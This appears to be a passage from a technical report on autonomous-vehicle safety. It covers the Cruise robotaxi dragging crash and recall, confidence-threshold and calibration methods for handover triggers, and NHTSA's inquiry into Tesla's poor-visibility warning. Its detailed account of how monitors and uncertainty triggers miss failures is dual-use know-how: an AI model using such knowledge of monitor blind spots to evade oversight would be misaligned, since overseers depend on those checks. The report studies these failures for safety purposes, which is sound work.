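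Sources disagree on whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid her. Exponent's own timings lend support to the paper's argument. To stop before reaching her, the car had to call for braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, and the Nissan had hit her about 2.1 seconds before that deadline. Exponent allows a human driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so a person would probably have been too late. Software can react much faster if it treats a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake. The Cruise car started braking and steering only a quarter of a second before contact, when it detected something in the space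 ahead, and it slowed by less than 1 km/h.

### How the car came to pull over

After a collision, a separate part of Cruise's software determined whether the car stayed put or pulled over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), this depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

The software located the impact using the position where it had last tracked the woman. She was lying on the ground just in front of the car, where the lidar sensors used for this task could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

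If the car had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, it mistook the collision for a side impact, which it rated as less severe and which called for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road. According to Exponent, Cruise intended this manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. The manoeuvre makes sense after a van scrapes the car's door, for example, because a damaged car standing in a busy lane can cause another crash.

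Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user, even if it had no label. The car therefore responded as it would have to a pedestrian struck on the side, and under its rules it could still drive on at the severity it had estimated. Unlike in Tempe, changing labels did not affect this choice.

Cruise's digital map also contained an error. The car first stopped in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the location, and the car moved off to find another after standing still for less than a tenth of a second.

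The car then dragged the woman about 6 metres (20 feet), reaching 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

A different rule, a check for malfunctions, ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body was impeding the car, and the left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. About 5.8 seconds after contact, the growing mismatch put the car into a fault state that required an immediate stop, and it came to rest three seconds later. This was the right response, but the software had not recognised that anyone was under the car. Without the stop, the dragging might have continued for up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of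 a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

### What the recall changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they were better at detecting people underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. Quinn Emanuel found that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", the industry's term for a very rare situation.

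In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. In the filing, Cruise did not explain which condition it had changed and mentioned no new way of detecting a person underneath the car. The recall covered the choice of response after a collision, so it did not address the planner's failure to anticipate the first collision.

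Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the old software could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in less than three years.

### When a safe stop is unsafe

A simple rule that a car must stay where it is after any collision can also be dangerous. *Automated vehicles* points out that a car stopped in a motorway lane has a strong reason to rejoin the traffic or reach the shoulder. If it has been standing for some time, however, other drivers may expect it to stay there, and moving off can confuse them. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) reviewed public records of stopped robotaxis in *When Stopping Fails* and found that the cars had blocked city traffic, hindered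 emergency crews and created access problems for passengers and pedestrians.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle carries it out without analysing its surroundings. This is a useful minimum requirement, but Cruise's car would have met it, because it used its sensors and map to choose a manoeuvre, even though both gave it wrong information.

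*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* addresses that problem more directly by proposing that, after a crash with a pedestrian, the car wait for a person to confirm remotely that it is safe to move. In San Francisco, the car stopped far too briefly for anyone to step in. One member of Cruise's remote staff later said that "you could see and hear the bumps", according to a colleague's interview notes, although Quinn Emanuel could not verify this.

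Remote staff can make mistakes too, as the assistant in Austin did with the school bus. Waiting also leaves the car in the road for longer. On a city street, a minute's obstruction is worth accepting to avoid driving over an injured person, but on a motorway the same wait could expose people in the car and behind it to a high-speed crash. A rule for moving after a collision therefore has to consider the road as well as the impact, and should require evidence that nobody is under or against the car.

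### Disclosure and the end of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to tell the authorities that its car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise staff met regulators on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff planned to show a video and wait for questions, and did not mention the dragging themselves. In several meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

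Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but not the regulators, which weakens that conclusion. The poor disclosure delayed outside scrutiny of the pull-over rule, though it did not cause the woman's injuries. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the manoeuvre, and only the third, due after 30 days, included it.

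Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business because, according to S&P Global, it thought expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. NHTSA closed its investigation the following month, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that none of Cruise's automated driving software was still in use on public roads. GM then took full ownership of Cruise and announced that it would build the company's technology into Super Cruise, its hands-free driver assistance system (GM, 2025).

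## What a calibrated confidence threshold measures

The investigators' accounts of the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco do not describe any trigger that fired because of a low confidence score. How much a threshold on such a score can catch depends on what the score measures, and a truck carrying traffic lights is a useful test case.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which Tesla's driver assistance disengaged because of traffic lights on a truck. The lights were not in use, but the car's display showed a stream of them passing through the vehicle. A person can tell at once that such lights don't apply to anyone. If one were lit red, a car that treated it as a working signal might brake on a motorway. In the simulations that Elhafsi and colleagues built around such scenes, the car stopped in the middle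 of junctions and on a freeway.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose the car's software has judged that a signal ahead governs its lane, and that p is the probability that this judgement is right. If the car acts on the judgement, it fails with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a failure. A handover has a cost too, because it interrupts the driver and carries some risk of its own. The car should hand over when

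(1 − p) × cost of failure > cost of handover

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − (cost of handover / cost of failure)

If a failure carries a loss of 1,000 and a handover a loss of 1, the cut-off is 0.999. At a 0.99 probability of success, driving on has an expected loss of 10, ten times that of a handover. At 0.9995, the expected loss is 0.5, so the car should drive on. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be measured in money, injuries or any other unit.

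Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. It belongs to the study of models that can decline to predict and pass the case to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this field.

The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of declining to differ from case to case. In a car, the cost of a handover is low when the driver is alert and the road is empty. With a sleeping driver and three seconds to spare, it might be 100 on the same scale, which lowers the cut-off to 0.9. The car should then keep driving on weaker evidence, because handing over has become a worse option. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how much the fallback matters in a small robot simulation. Costs and collisions rose substantially when a robot with low confidence moved straight ahead instead of waiting.

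A score only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.8 cut-off, where it makes no difference whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. Small errors in the score therefore matter only near the cut-off, where they change decisions. Errors near a cut-off of 0.999 are hard to measure, because a developer needs about 3,000 judgements scored 0.999, without a single mistake, to show with 95% confidence that such judgements fail no more than once in 1,000.

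Research teams often search for a threshold that works instead of deriving one. *GEMINUS* (2025) describes a driving system with several specialised models and a general model that takes over when the system is too uncertain about the type of scene. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on simulated drives, and 0.5 gave the best driving score. That result still depends on how serious each kind of error is considered to be, because the benchmark's designers set the penalties for collisions and delays.

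The choice of threshold can matter more than the method behind the score. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* compared seven ways of estimating uncertainty and found that they typically agreed more than 99% of the time on whether to act. Acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, which still left about one in five of those predictions wrong.

### Turning scores into probabilities

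Chow's rule requires a true probability, and a neural network supplies only a score. For each label on its list, the network computes a raw number. The softmax function then turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

score for label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw number for label k, and K is the number of labels. If the raw numbers are 8 for "traffic light", 3 for "street lamp" and 1 for "road sign", the scores are about 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. They add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula does not ensure that the network is right 99.2% of the time when its top score is 0.992.

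To measure how far a network falls short of perfect calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort its judgements into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − average score_m|

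Here n_m is the number of judgements in bin m and n is the total. Suppose one bin holds 800 judgements with an average score of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and another holds 200 with an average score of 0.60, of which 60% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0, or 4%.

Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4% to 10% in most of the image and text classifiers they tested. When sorting small photographs into 100 classes, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small network of an older design. The larger network was more accurate than the small one, but its confidence scores had increased more than its accuracy.

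Temperature scaling, the simplest repair tested, also worked best on images. It divides every raw number by the same constant, T, before the softmax step. Developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the raw numbers in the example above become 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and the top score drops from 0.99 to 0.90. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

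After calibration, the label with the highest score stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before. If there are only two labels, the judgements also keep their order from least to most confident, so a developer could get the same handovers by moving the threshold instead of calibrating the scores. Calibration helps the developer choose the threshold, but it doesn't make wrong judgements easier to separate from right ones.

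A model that gives every answer a score of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on that score can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of five models that answer questions about images in words. On questions from French driving theory tests, the model with the lowest calibration error, 13.5%, separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 49.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The comparison is imperfect because the study used different uncertainty scores to measure calibration and separation.

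### Sixty truck scenes in ten thousand

A camera model labels the lights on the truck "traffic light" with a score of 0.99. The label is correct and the confidence is justified, so a threshold on this score should not trigger disengagement, but the car still has to ignore the lights.

Developers could instead train the model to judge whether a signal governs the car's lane, which is closer to what the planner needs. Suppose the model makes 10,000 such judgements, all with a score of 0.99, and 100 are wrong. Its calibration is perfect. But the errors may be distributed like this (the numbers are invented):

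| Scenes | Judgements | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrying traffic lights | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| All others | 9,940 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

With a cut-off of 0.98, the car acts on all 10,000 judgements, including the 50 wrong ones about trucks. Raising the cut-off to 0.999 makes it hand over 10,000 times to avoid 100 errors. No cut-off separates the truck scenes from the others, although the true probability of being right in them is only about 0.17. Under Chow's rule, the car would hand over at that probability even if a failure were only slightly worse than a handover.

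Several separate problems can produce a result like this, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

One problem is that developers have scored detectors on whether something is a traffic light, rather than on whether the light applies to the car. Those questions have different answers for the lights on the truck. Elhafsi and colleagues note that common training datasets don't distinguish working lights from lights that a car should disregard. *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) introduced an American dataset that marks which lights affect the driver's decisions. A detector trained to give those lights extra weight found more of them. That work deals with identifying the relevant signal among several at a junction, but the same kind of label could cover lights on a truck.

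Softmax also divides the whole score among only the labels that the developers provided. If there is no label for a traffic light carried as cargo, most of the score will probably go to "traffic light". Developers can add the missing label once they know about the problem, but the car may then encounter another object without a label, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, which Elhafsi and colleagues cite as a cause of dangerous braking in Teslas.

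Most detectors score each object separately. If a truck is carrying traffic lights, the truck and each light may score 0.99, but no score reflects that the lights are on the truck. Elhafsi and colleagues call such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things. They argue that even a perception model with perfect uncertainty estimates could report a sign on a billboard without flagging it as unusual.

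Calibration is also an average, as the table illustrates, so 60 bad cases barely affect a total of 10,000. This problem would remain even if the developers had asked the right question and scored the lights and the truck together.

An object that the detector misses has no confidence score. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a traffic light detector that mostly erred by missing lights rather than mistaking red for green. In one case, a passing lorry hid a red light. The truck example can fail this way too. Elhafsi and colleagues simulated the truck with a model of Tesla's Cybertruck, which the car's perception system often failed to detect. The system then registered the traffic lights but not the truck carrying them.

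Conditions can also change after calibration, whereas Guo and colleagues assume that the network will meet examples from the same distribution used to calibrate it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the distribution changed. In tests by Mammen and colleagues, artificial glare cut one general-purpose model's accuracy on street scenes from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5% to 63.4%. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 92% without glare and 93% with it. A carmaker can add a separate trigger for poor visibility, as Tesla has, but glare is only one of many ways conditions can change.

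### Noise and lack of knowledge

Researchers who work on uncertainty would call a single softmax score crude, and their first improvement is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from noise or chance in the situation itself. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. More training data won't reveal which it will do, so the prediction has to list both paths with probabilities. The second kind arises when the network was trained on too few similar examples, and more data would reduce it.

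An ensemble can tell these apart. Developers train several networks separately on the same task and compare their answers. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random. The usual measure of the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two options.

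Suppose four networks classify a traffic light as red or green. If each gives both colours a probability of 0.5, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference between the two entropies is 0, and the uncertainty comes from the image, perhaps because of low sun. If two networks give red a probability of 1 and the other two give green a probability of 1, the average prediction is the same and still has an entropy of 1 bit. But each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the difference is 1 bit and the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the networks have learned. A threshold on the average score would treat the two cases alike.

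In the truck example, an ensemble helps only if its members' predictions differ. Networks trained on the same images, in which traffic lights nearly always control traffic, may all make the same wrong prediction.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. Hendrickx and colleagues call this "novelty rejection", which covers cases unlike anything in the training data. They distinguish it from "ambiguity rejection", which covers regions where the model can't reliably learn the correct answer. A novelty detector can run before the main model and doesn't need that model's score.

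Elhafsi and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on simulated drives past trucks with traffic lights and billboards with stop signs. They set each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary drives. A monitor that estimated the object detector's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge caught 63% of the truck cases but only 13% of the billboard cases. A monitor that measured how far the image lay from ordinary driving scenes caught 47% of the truck cases and 31% of the billboard cases. A language-model monitor caught most cases of both kinds.

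The 63% result is respectable, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The perception system often missed the Cybertruck, so many of these scenes also contained an ordinary detection error, which the monitor is designed to find. On the truck and billboard drives, the distance-based monitor raised false alarms in 23% and 30% of the observations with nothing unusual in view, although its threshold was supposed to allow 5%.

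Unfamiliar scenes are also not always the ones in which a system fails. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested how well novelty measured inside LaneSegNet, a model that maps the surrounding lanes from camera images, predicted an average lane error of more than half a metre. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, novelty scored between 0.636 and 0.729, depending on which of the model's internal data they used. A monitor trained on past errors scored 0.825. The best novelty monitor flagged 16% of the images, and the average error in the rest was 47 centimetres, compared with 50 for the whole set.

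### Disagreement between plans

Researchers can also measure uncertainty in the car's plans instead of in its object labels. A plan depends on everything in the scene, so this avoids some of the problems with scoring confidence on the wrong question or scoring each object separately. If some of the planner's candidate paths brake for the lights on the truck and others drive on, their disagreement reveals uncertainty even though every label has a score of 0.99.

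*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that produces 128 candidate paths from each set of camera and lidar data. If the speeds in these paths vary by more than a set amount, the car brakes. On one simulated benchmark, this rule raised the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, from 76.4 to 78.1. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. On a second benchmark with denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and its score fell from 62.6 to 61.9.

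These differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was about five points. Wintel and colleagues checked whether the car was safer only because it drove more slowly. Cutting its speed everywhere raised the score by a similar amount but caused more timeouts, so the rule does seem to make the car brake at better moments than a general slowdown would.

In 83 of the 100 most uncertain moments in one set of drives, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. The other 17 had no visible cause. Collisions occurred in seven of the 100 scenes and unsafe behaviour in nine more, so handing over control in all 100 would often have been needless. The variation in speed also doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from noise or lack of knowledge. A planner may produce both fast and slow paths because another driver's next move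 is unpredictable, or because its training never covered the scene.

*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between plans to decide when to ask a person for help. Its uncertainty score combines how much the candidate paths differ at one moment with how much the average path changes from one moment to the next. The second measure would respond to instability like that in Tempe, where the predicted path of the pedestrian kept changing. When the score passes a threshold, the system requests human input, and a vision-language model then chooses between the person's plan and the car's or combines them.

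Across 180 simulated scenarios, the collision rate fell from 46.1% to 38.9%, and route completion rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. Many of the improvements came in construction zones and around open car doors and partly parked vehicles, where context matters most. These results are good evidence that disagreement between plans can expose some problems in interpreting a scene. Nguyen and colleagues report 90% recall for the trigger, but that figure covers moments when the planner was uncertain, which were not necessarily the moments when it was wrong. The gains also depend on the quality of the human plans and of the model that judged them, and Nguyen and colleagues left more extensive human-in-the-loop tests for future work.

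The best numerical case for uncertainty comes from *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, by Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg. The researchers trained simulated cars by letting them drive among copies of themselves. Half of the cars earned rewards for making their neighbours more uncertain, which exposed the others to difficult situations. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers used Monte Carlo dropout. They applied the entropy formula above to the choice of action and added the spread in the network's estimates of how well the drive would go.

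They then sorted 113,000 test episodes by uncertainty. The car failed, by colliding, leaving the road or not finishing the trip, in 1.01% of the least uncertain tenth and 14.96% of the most uncertain tenth. After they fitted a simple curve to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure, the calibration error on new maps was only 1.4%.

A trigger that fired on the most uncertain tenth of episodes would still miss many failures. The rates of the three kinds of failure add up to about 3.6% over all episodes, which implies that this tenth contained between 40% and 60% of the failures. About 85% of the trigger's alarms would be false. These error rates may be acceptable for a warning that slows the car a little, but a driver would soon tire of so many takeover requests.

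The result also has little bearing on the truck. The simulated cars received the shape of the road and the positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users, but not traffic lights. The truck would therefore have appeared only as a moving vehicle. Marvi and colleagues also left traffic rules out of the reward, and they note that the cars don't necessarily keep to their lanes or respect right of way. Their uncertainty score predicts failure at a task that did not include obeying traffic lights or knowing when to ignore them.

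Disagreement between plans has a similar limit in systems that do receive camera images. If the planner learned from drives in which cars always braked for red lights, all 128 candidate paths may include braking for a red light on a truck.

### Guarantees and the scenes they cover

Conformal prediction offers something the other methods lack, a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the common "split" version, which works as follows for a prediction of where the truck will be in two seconds:

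1. Collect recorded cases that the model did not train on, for example 999 of them.
2. For each case, measure the distance between the predicted position and the actual one.
3. Sort the distances and choose a coverage level, such as 95%. Multiply this level by the number of cases plus one, which gives 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, and take the 950th smallest distance.
4. If that distance is 1.8 metres, draw a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres around each new prediction.

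The true position will lie inside the circle at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model is. A poor model gets a larger circle. This guarantee requires only that the new cases be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which they are if both come independently from the same distribution. A planner can slow down or request a takeover if a circle overlaps the car's path. For labels, the method produces a set. If the set contains both "governs my lane" and "does not govern my lane", that is a reason to ask for help.

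The guarantee works well in driving experiments that meet its condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to an ensemble and to Monte Carlo dropout, and coverage came close to the 95% target in both cases. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026), the standard method covered 95.0% of vehicle positions on average over 500 calibration runs.

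Individual runs varied around that average, and a car on the road uses the result of just one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) deals with this by adding a margin to the coverage level:

margin = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of calibration cases and β is the accepted risk that they are unrepresentative by chance. With 1,000 cases and a β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A developer who wants 95% coverage from this particular set of cases should therefore use the 98.9% level, which makes the circles larger.

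Even then, the guarantee is an average over scenes. In Barber and colleagues' example, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. The table of truck scenes has the same structure. Earlier mathematicians proved that the 95% cannot be usefully guaranteed for each individual scene without assumptions about the data. If inputs can vary continuously, any method with that guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average width. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result and treats it as a fundamental limit.

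Barber and colleagues therefore asked for less: 95% coverage within any group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to guarantee this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the 0.5% of cases that fail all fell within one such group, they would make up no more than 5% of it. The researchers proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. The truck scenes make up only 0.6% of the 10,000 judgements. Protecting a group that small in the same way would require 99.97% coverage overall, and the car would have to work with very wide ranges on every ordinary drive.

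Developers can do much better if they name the groups in advance. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of crash injuries, gives a separate guarantee for each of its groups. Driving researchers often pool their data instead. For example, *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on a pool of 100 drives each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The resulting guarantee applies to a fleet spread evenly over the three cities, and coverage in Boston alone could be lower.

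The guarantee can also collapse when new cases come from a different place than the calibration data. The clearest figures come from medicine. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage fell below 30% for all five on patients from a different dataset. A robotaxi company that moves its cars to a new city faces the same risk until it has collected enough local data to recalibrate.

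Calibrating by scene type would fix the truck example if the developers had thought to do it. They would group the 60 truck scenes, find that only 10 of the judgements were right, and replace the score of 0.99 with about 0.17. That score would fall below any reasonable threshold and trigger a handover. But 60 examples can support a conformal guarantee of at most 98.4%, and a 99.9% guarantee for this type of scene would require at least 999.

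Calibrating by scene type would also require the car to recognise the type as it drove. If it could recognise a truck carrying traffic lights, a developer could program it to ignore them without a handover. Calibration by scene type is more useful where the type is easy to recognise but the right action is hard to determine, such as at a junction with several sets of signals. Scenes without a named type would still be calibrated together, so a high confidence score may be accurate on average but badly wrong for a car behind such a truck.

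## Tesla's warning for poor visibility

A confidence threshold can't respond to a vehicle that the cameras didn't detect, because an undetected object has no score. Developers can partly address this problem with software that monitors the camera picture and warns the driver when glare, fog or dust makes it too poor to drive by. Tesla's cars have such a monitor, and the US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether it works.

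The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter to NHTSA, calls it a "partial automation system". The driver also decides where and in what weather to use it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) raised the concern that drivers who had crashed may not have known they were responsible for that decision.

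In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which it released to new and existing cars through a software update.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes in which a Tesla had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of them killed a pedestrian. It involved a Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

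On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles, now including newer model years, and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

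NHTSA had also narrowed its investigation to the trigger. In 2024 the alleged problem was that the car failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 it was that the degradation detection system failed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

### Warnings that came too late

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes in which the system missed the poor visibility or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

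These are missed triggers, and they were more dangerous because the software also failed to detect the vehicle ahead. When glare washes out the car ahead, the software may treat the road as clear and not slow down. The visibility monitor is supposed to detect this situation. If it fails too, the car gives the driver no sign that anything is wrong.

A second type of sensor would offer another check. If radar detects a vehicle where the cameras show an empty lane, the disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong. With cameras alone, the software has to judge the picture's quality mostly from the picture itself. Losing track of a vehicle could also be a warning sign, since a car does not vanish from an open lane. But vehicles regularly disappear behind bends and trucks, so a trigger based on this would need to rule out such cases.

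Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, because a driver can ignore an earlier alert or still react too slowly. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original and updated systems.

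Nine crashes don't show how often the warning fails. When an alert comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so the successes go unrecorded. Some failures may be missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### What NHTSA wants to know about the threshold

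In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a rare public example of what a regulator thinks it needs to know to judge a confidence threshold. For every alert that drivers see in poor visibility, the agency asked for the conditions that trigger it and the confidence value at which it appears.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the classification cut-off, the reasons for any changes to it, and the size of the training data, including how many examples show fog, glare or dust. These questions suggest that both are trained models that classify camera images, though Tesla's own description is not public.

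NHTSA also wants four counts for each of them: true positives (needed warnings), false positives (needless warnings), false negatives (missed warnings) and true negatives (no warning and none needed). The invented figures below show why it needs all four. Suppose a monitor scores each minute of driving from 0 for a clear picture to 1 for a useless one, and warns when the score exceeds a cut-off. Out of 100,000 minutes, 200 need a warning.

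| Cut-off (invented example) | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 120 | 20 | 99,780 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 60 | 560 | 99,240 |
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 5,510 | 94,290 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the driver gets a needless warning about once every 83 hours, but the monitor misses 60% of the dangerous minutes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the misses to 5% but produces more than three needless warnings an hour, which drivers would soon learn to ignore. A cut-off of 0.6 gives one needless warning every three hours and still misses 30% of the dangerous minutes.

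Overall accuracy would hide all of this. At a cut-off of 0.9, the monitor is right in 99.86% of minutes, but a monitor that never gave a warning would be right in 99.8%. Publishing the cut-off alone would not help either, because nobody can tell how cautious 0.9 is without knowing how the model scores real scenes.

Like an average calibration error, the four counts can hide poor performance in one condition. For example, a monitor could work well in fog but poorly in glare. NHTSA asks how many examples of each condition the datasets contain, but does not explicitly ask for separate error counts for fog, glare and dust.

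The agency is also requiring Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, and any effect those changes had on the number of real hazards missed. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe involved the same trade-off between avoiding false alarms and responding to real hazards.

### Timing, colour and sound

A warning can count as a true positive but come too late to be useful. NHTSA therefore also asks how long after the fog or glare comes into view the system recognises it, decides whether to stay engaged, alerts the driver and, where applicable, disengages.

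Suppose the system takes two seconds to recognise a bank of fog and one more to show an alert, and the driver then takes the average 2.72 seconds that Liang and colleagues cite to respond. In those 5.72 seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels about 175 metres, which may be farther than anyone can see in the fog.

The driver also has to notice the alert. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road or at a phone can easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a good reason, for example if the chime often sounded in mild conditions and annoyed people. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away. The UN regulation for lane-keeping systems, which lets drivers look away from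 the road, does not allow a purely visual takeover request.

Some of Tesla's visibility alerts may never reach the driver. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the number of alerts of each type, including "non-driver facing" ones. If the software raised an internal alert ten seconds before a crash but the driver saw no alert, then the software had detected the problem, and the fault lay in how Tesla decided which alerts to show, which retraining the model would not fix.

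### Tesla's defence

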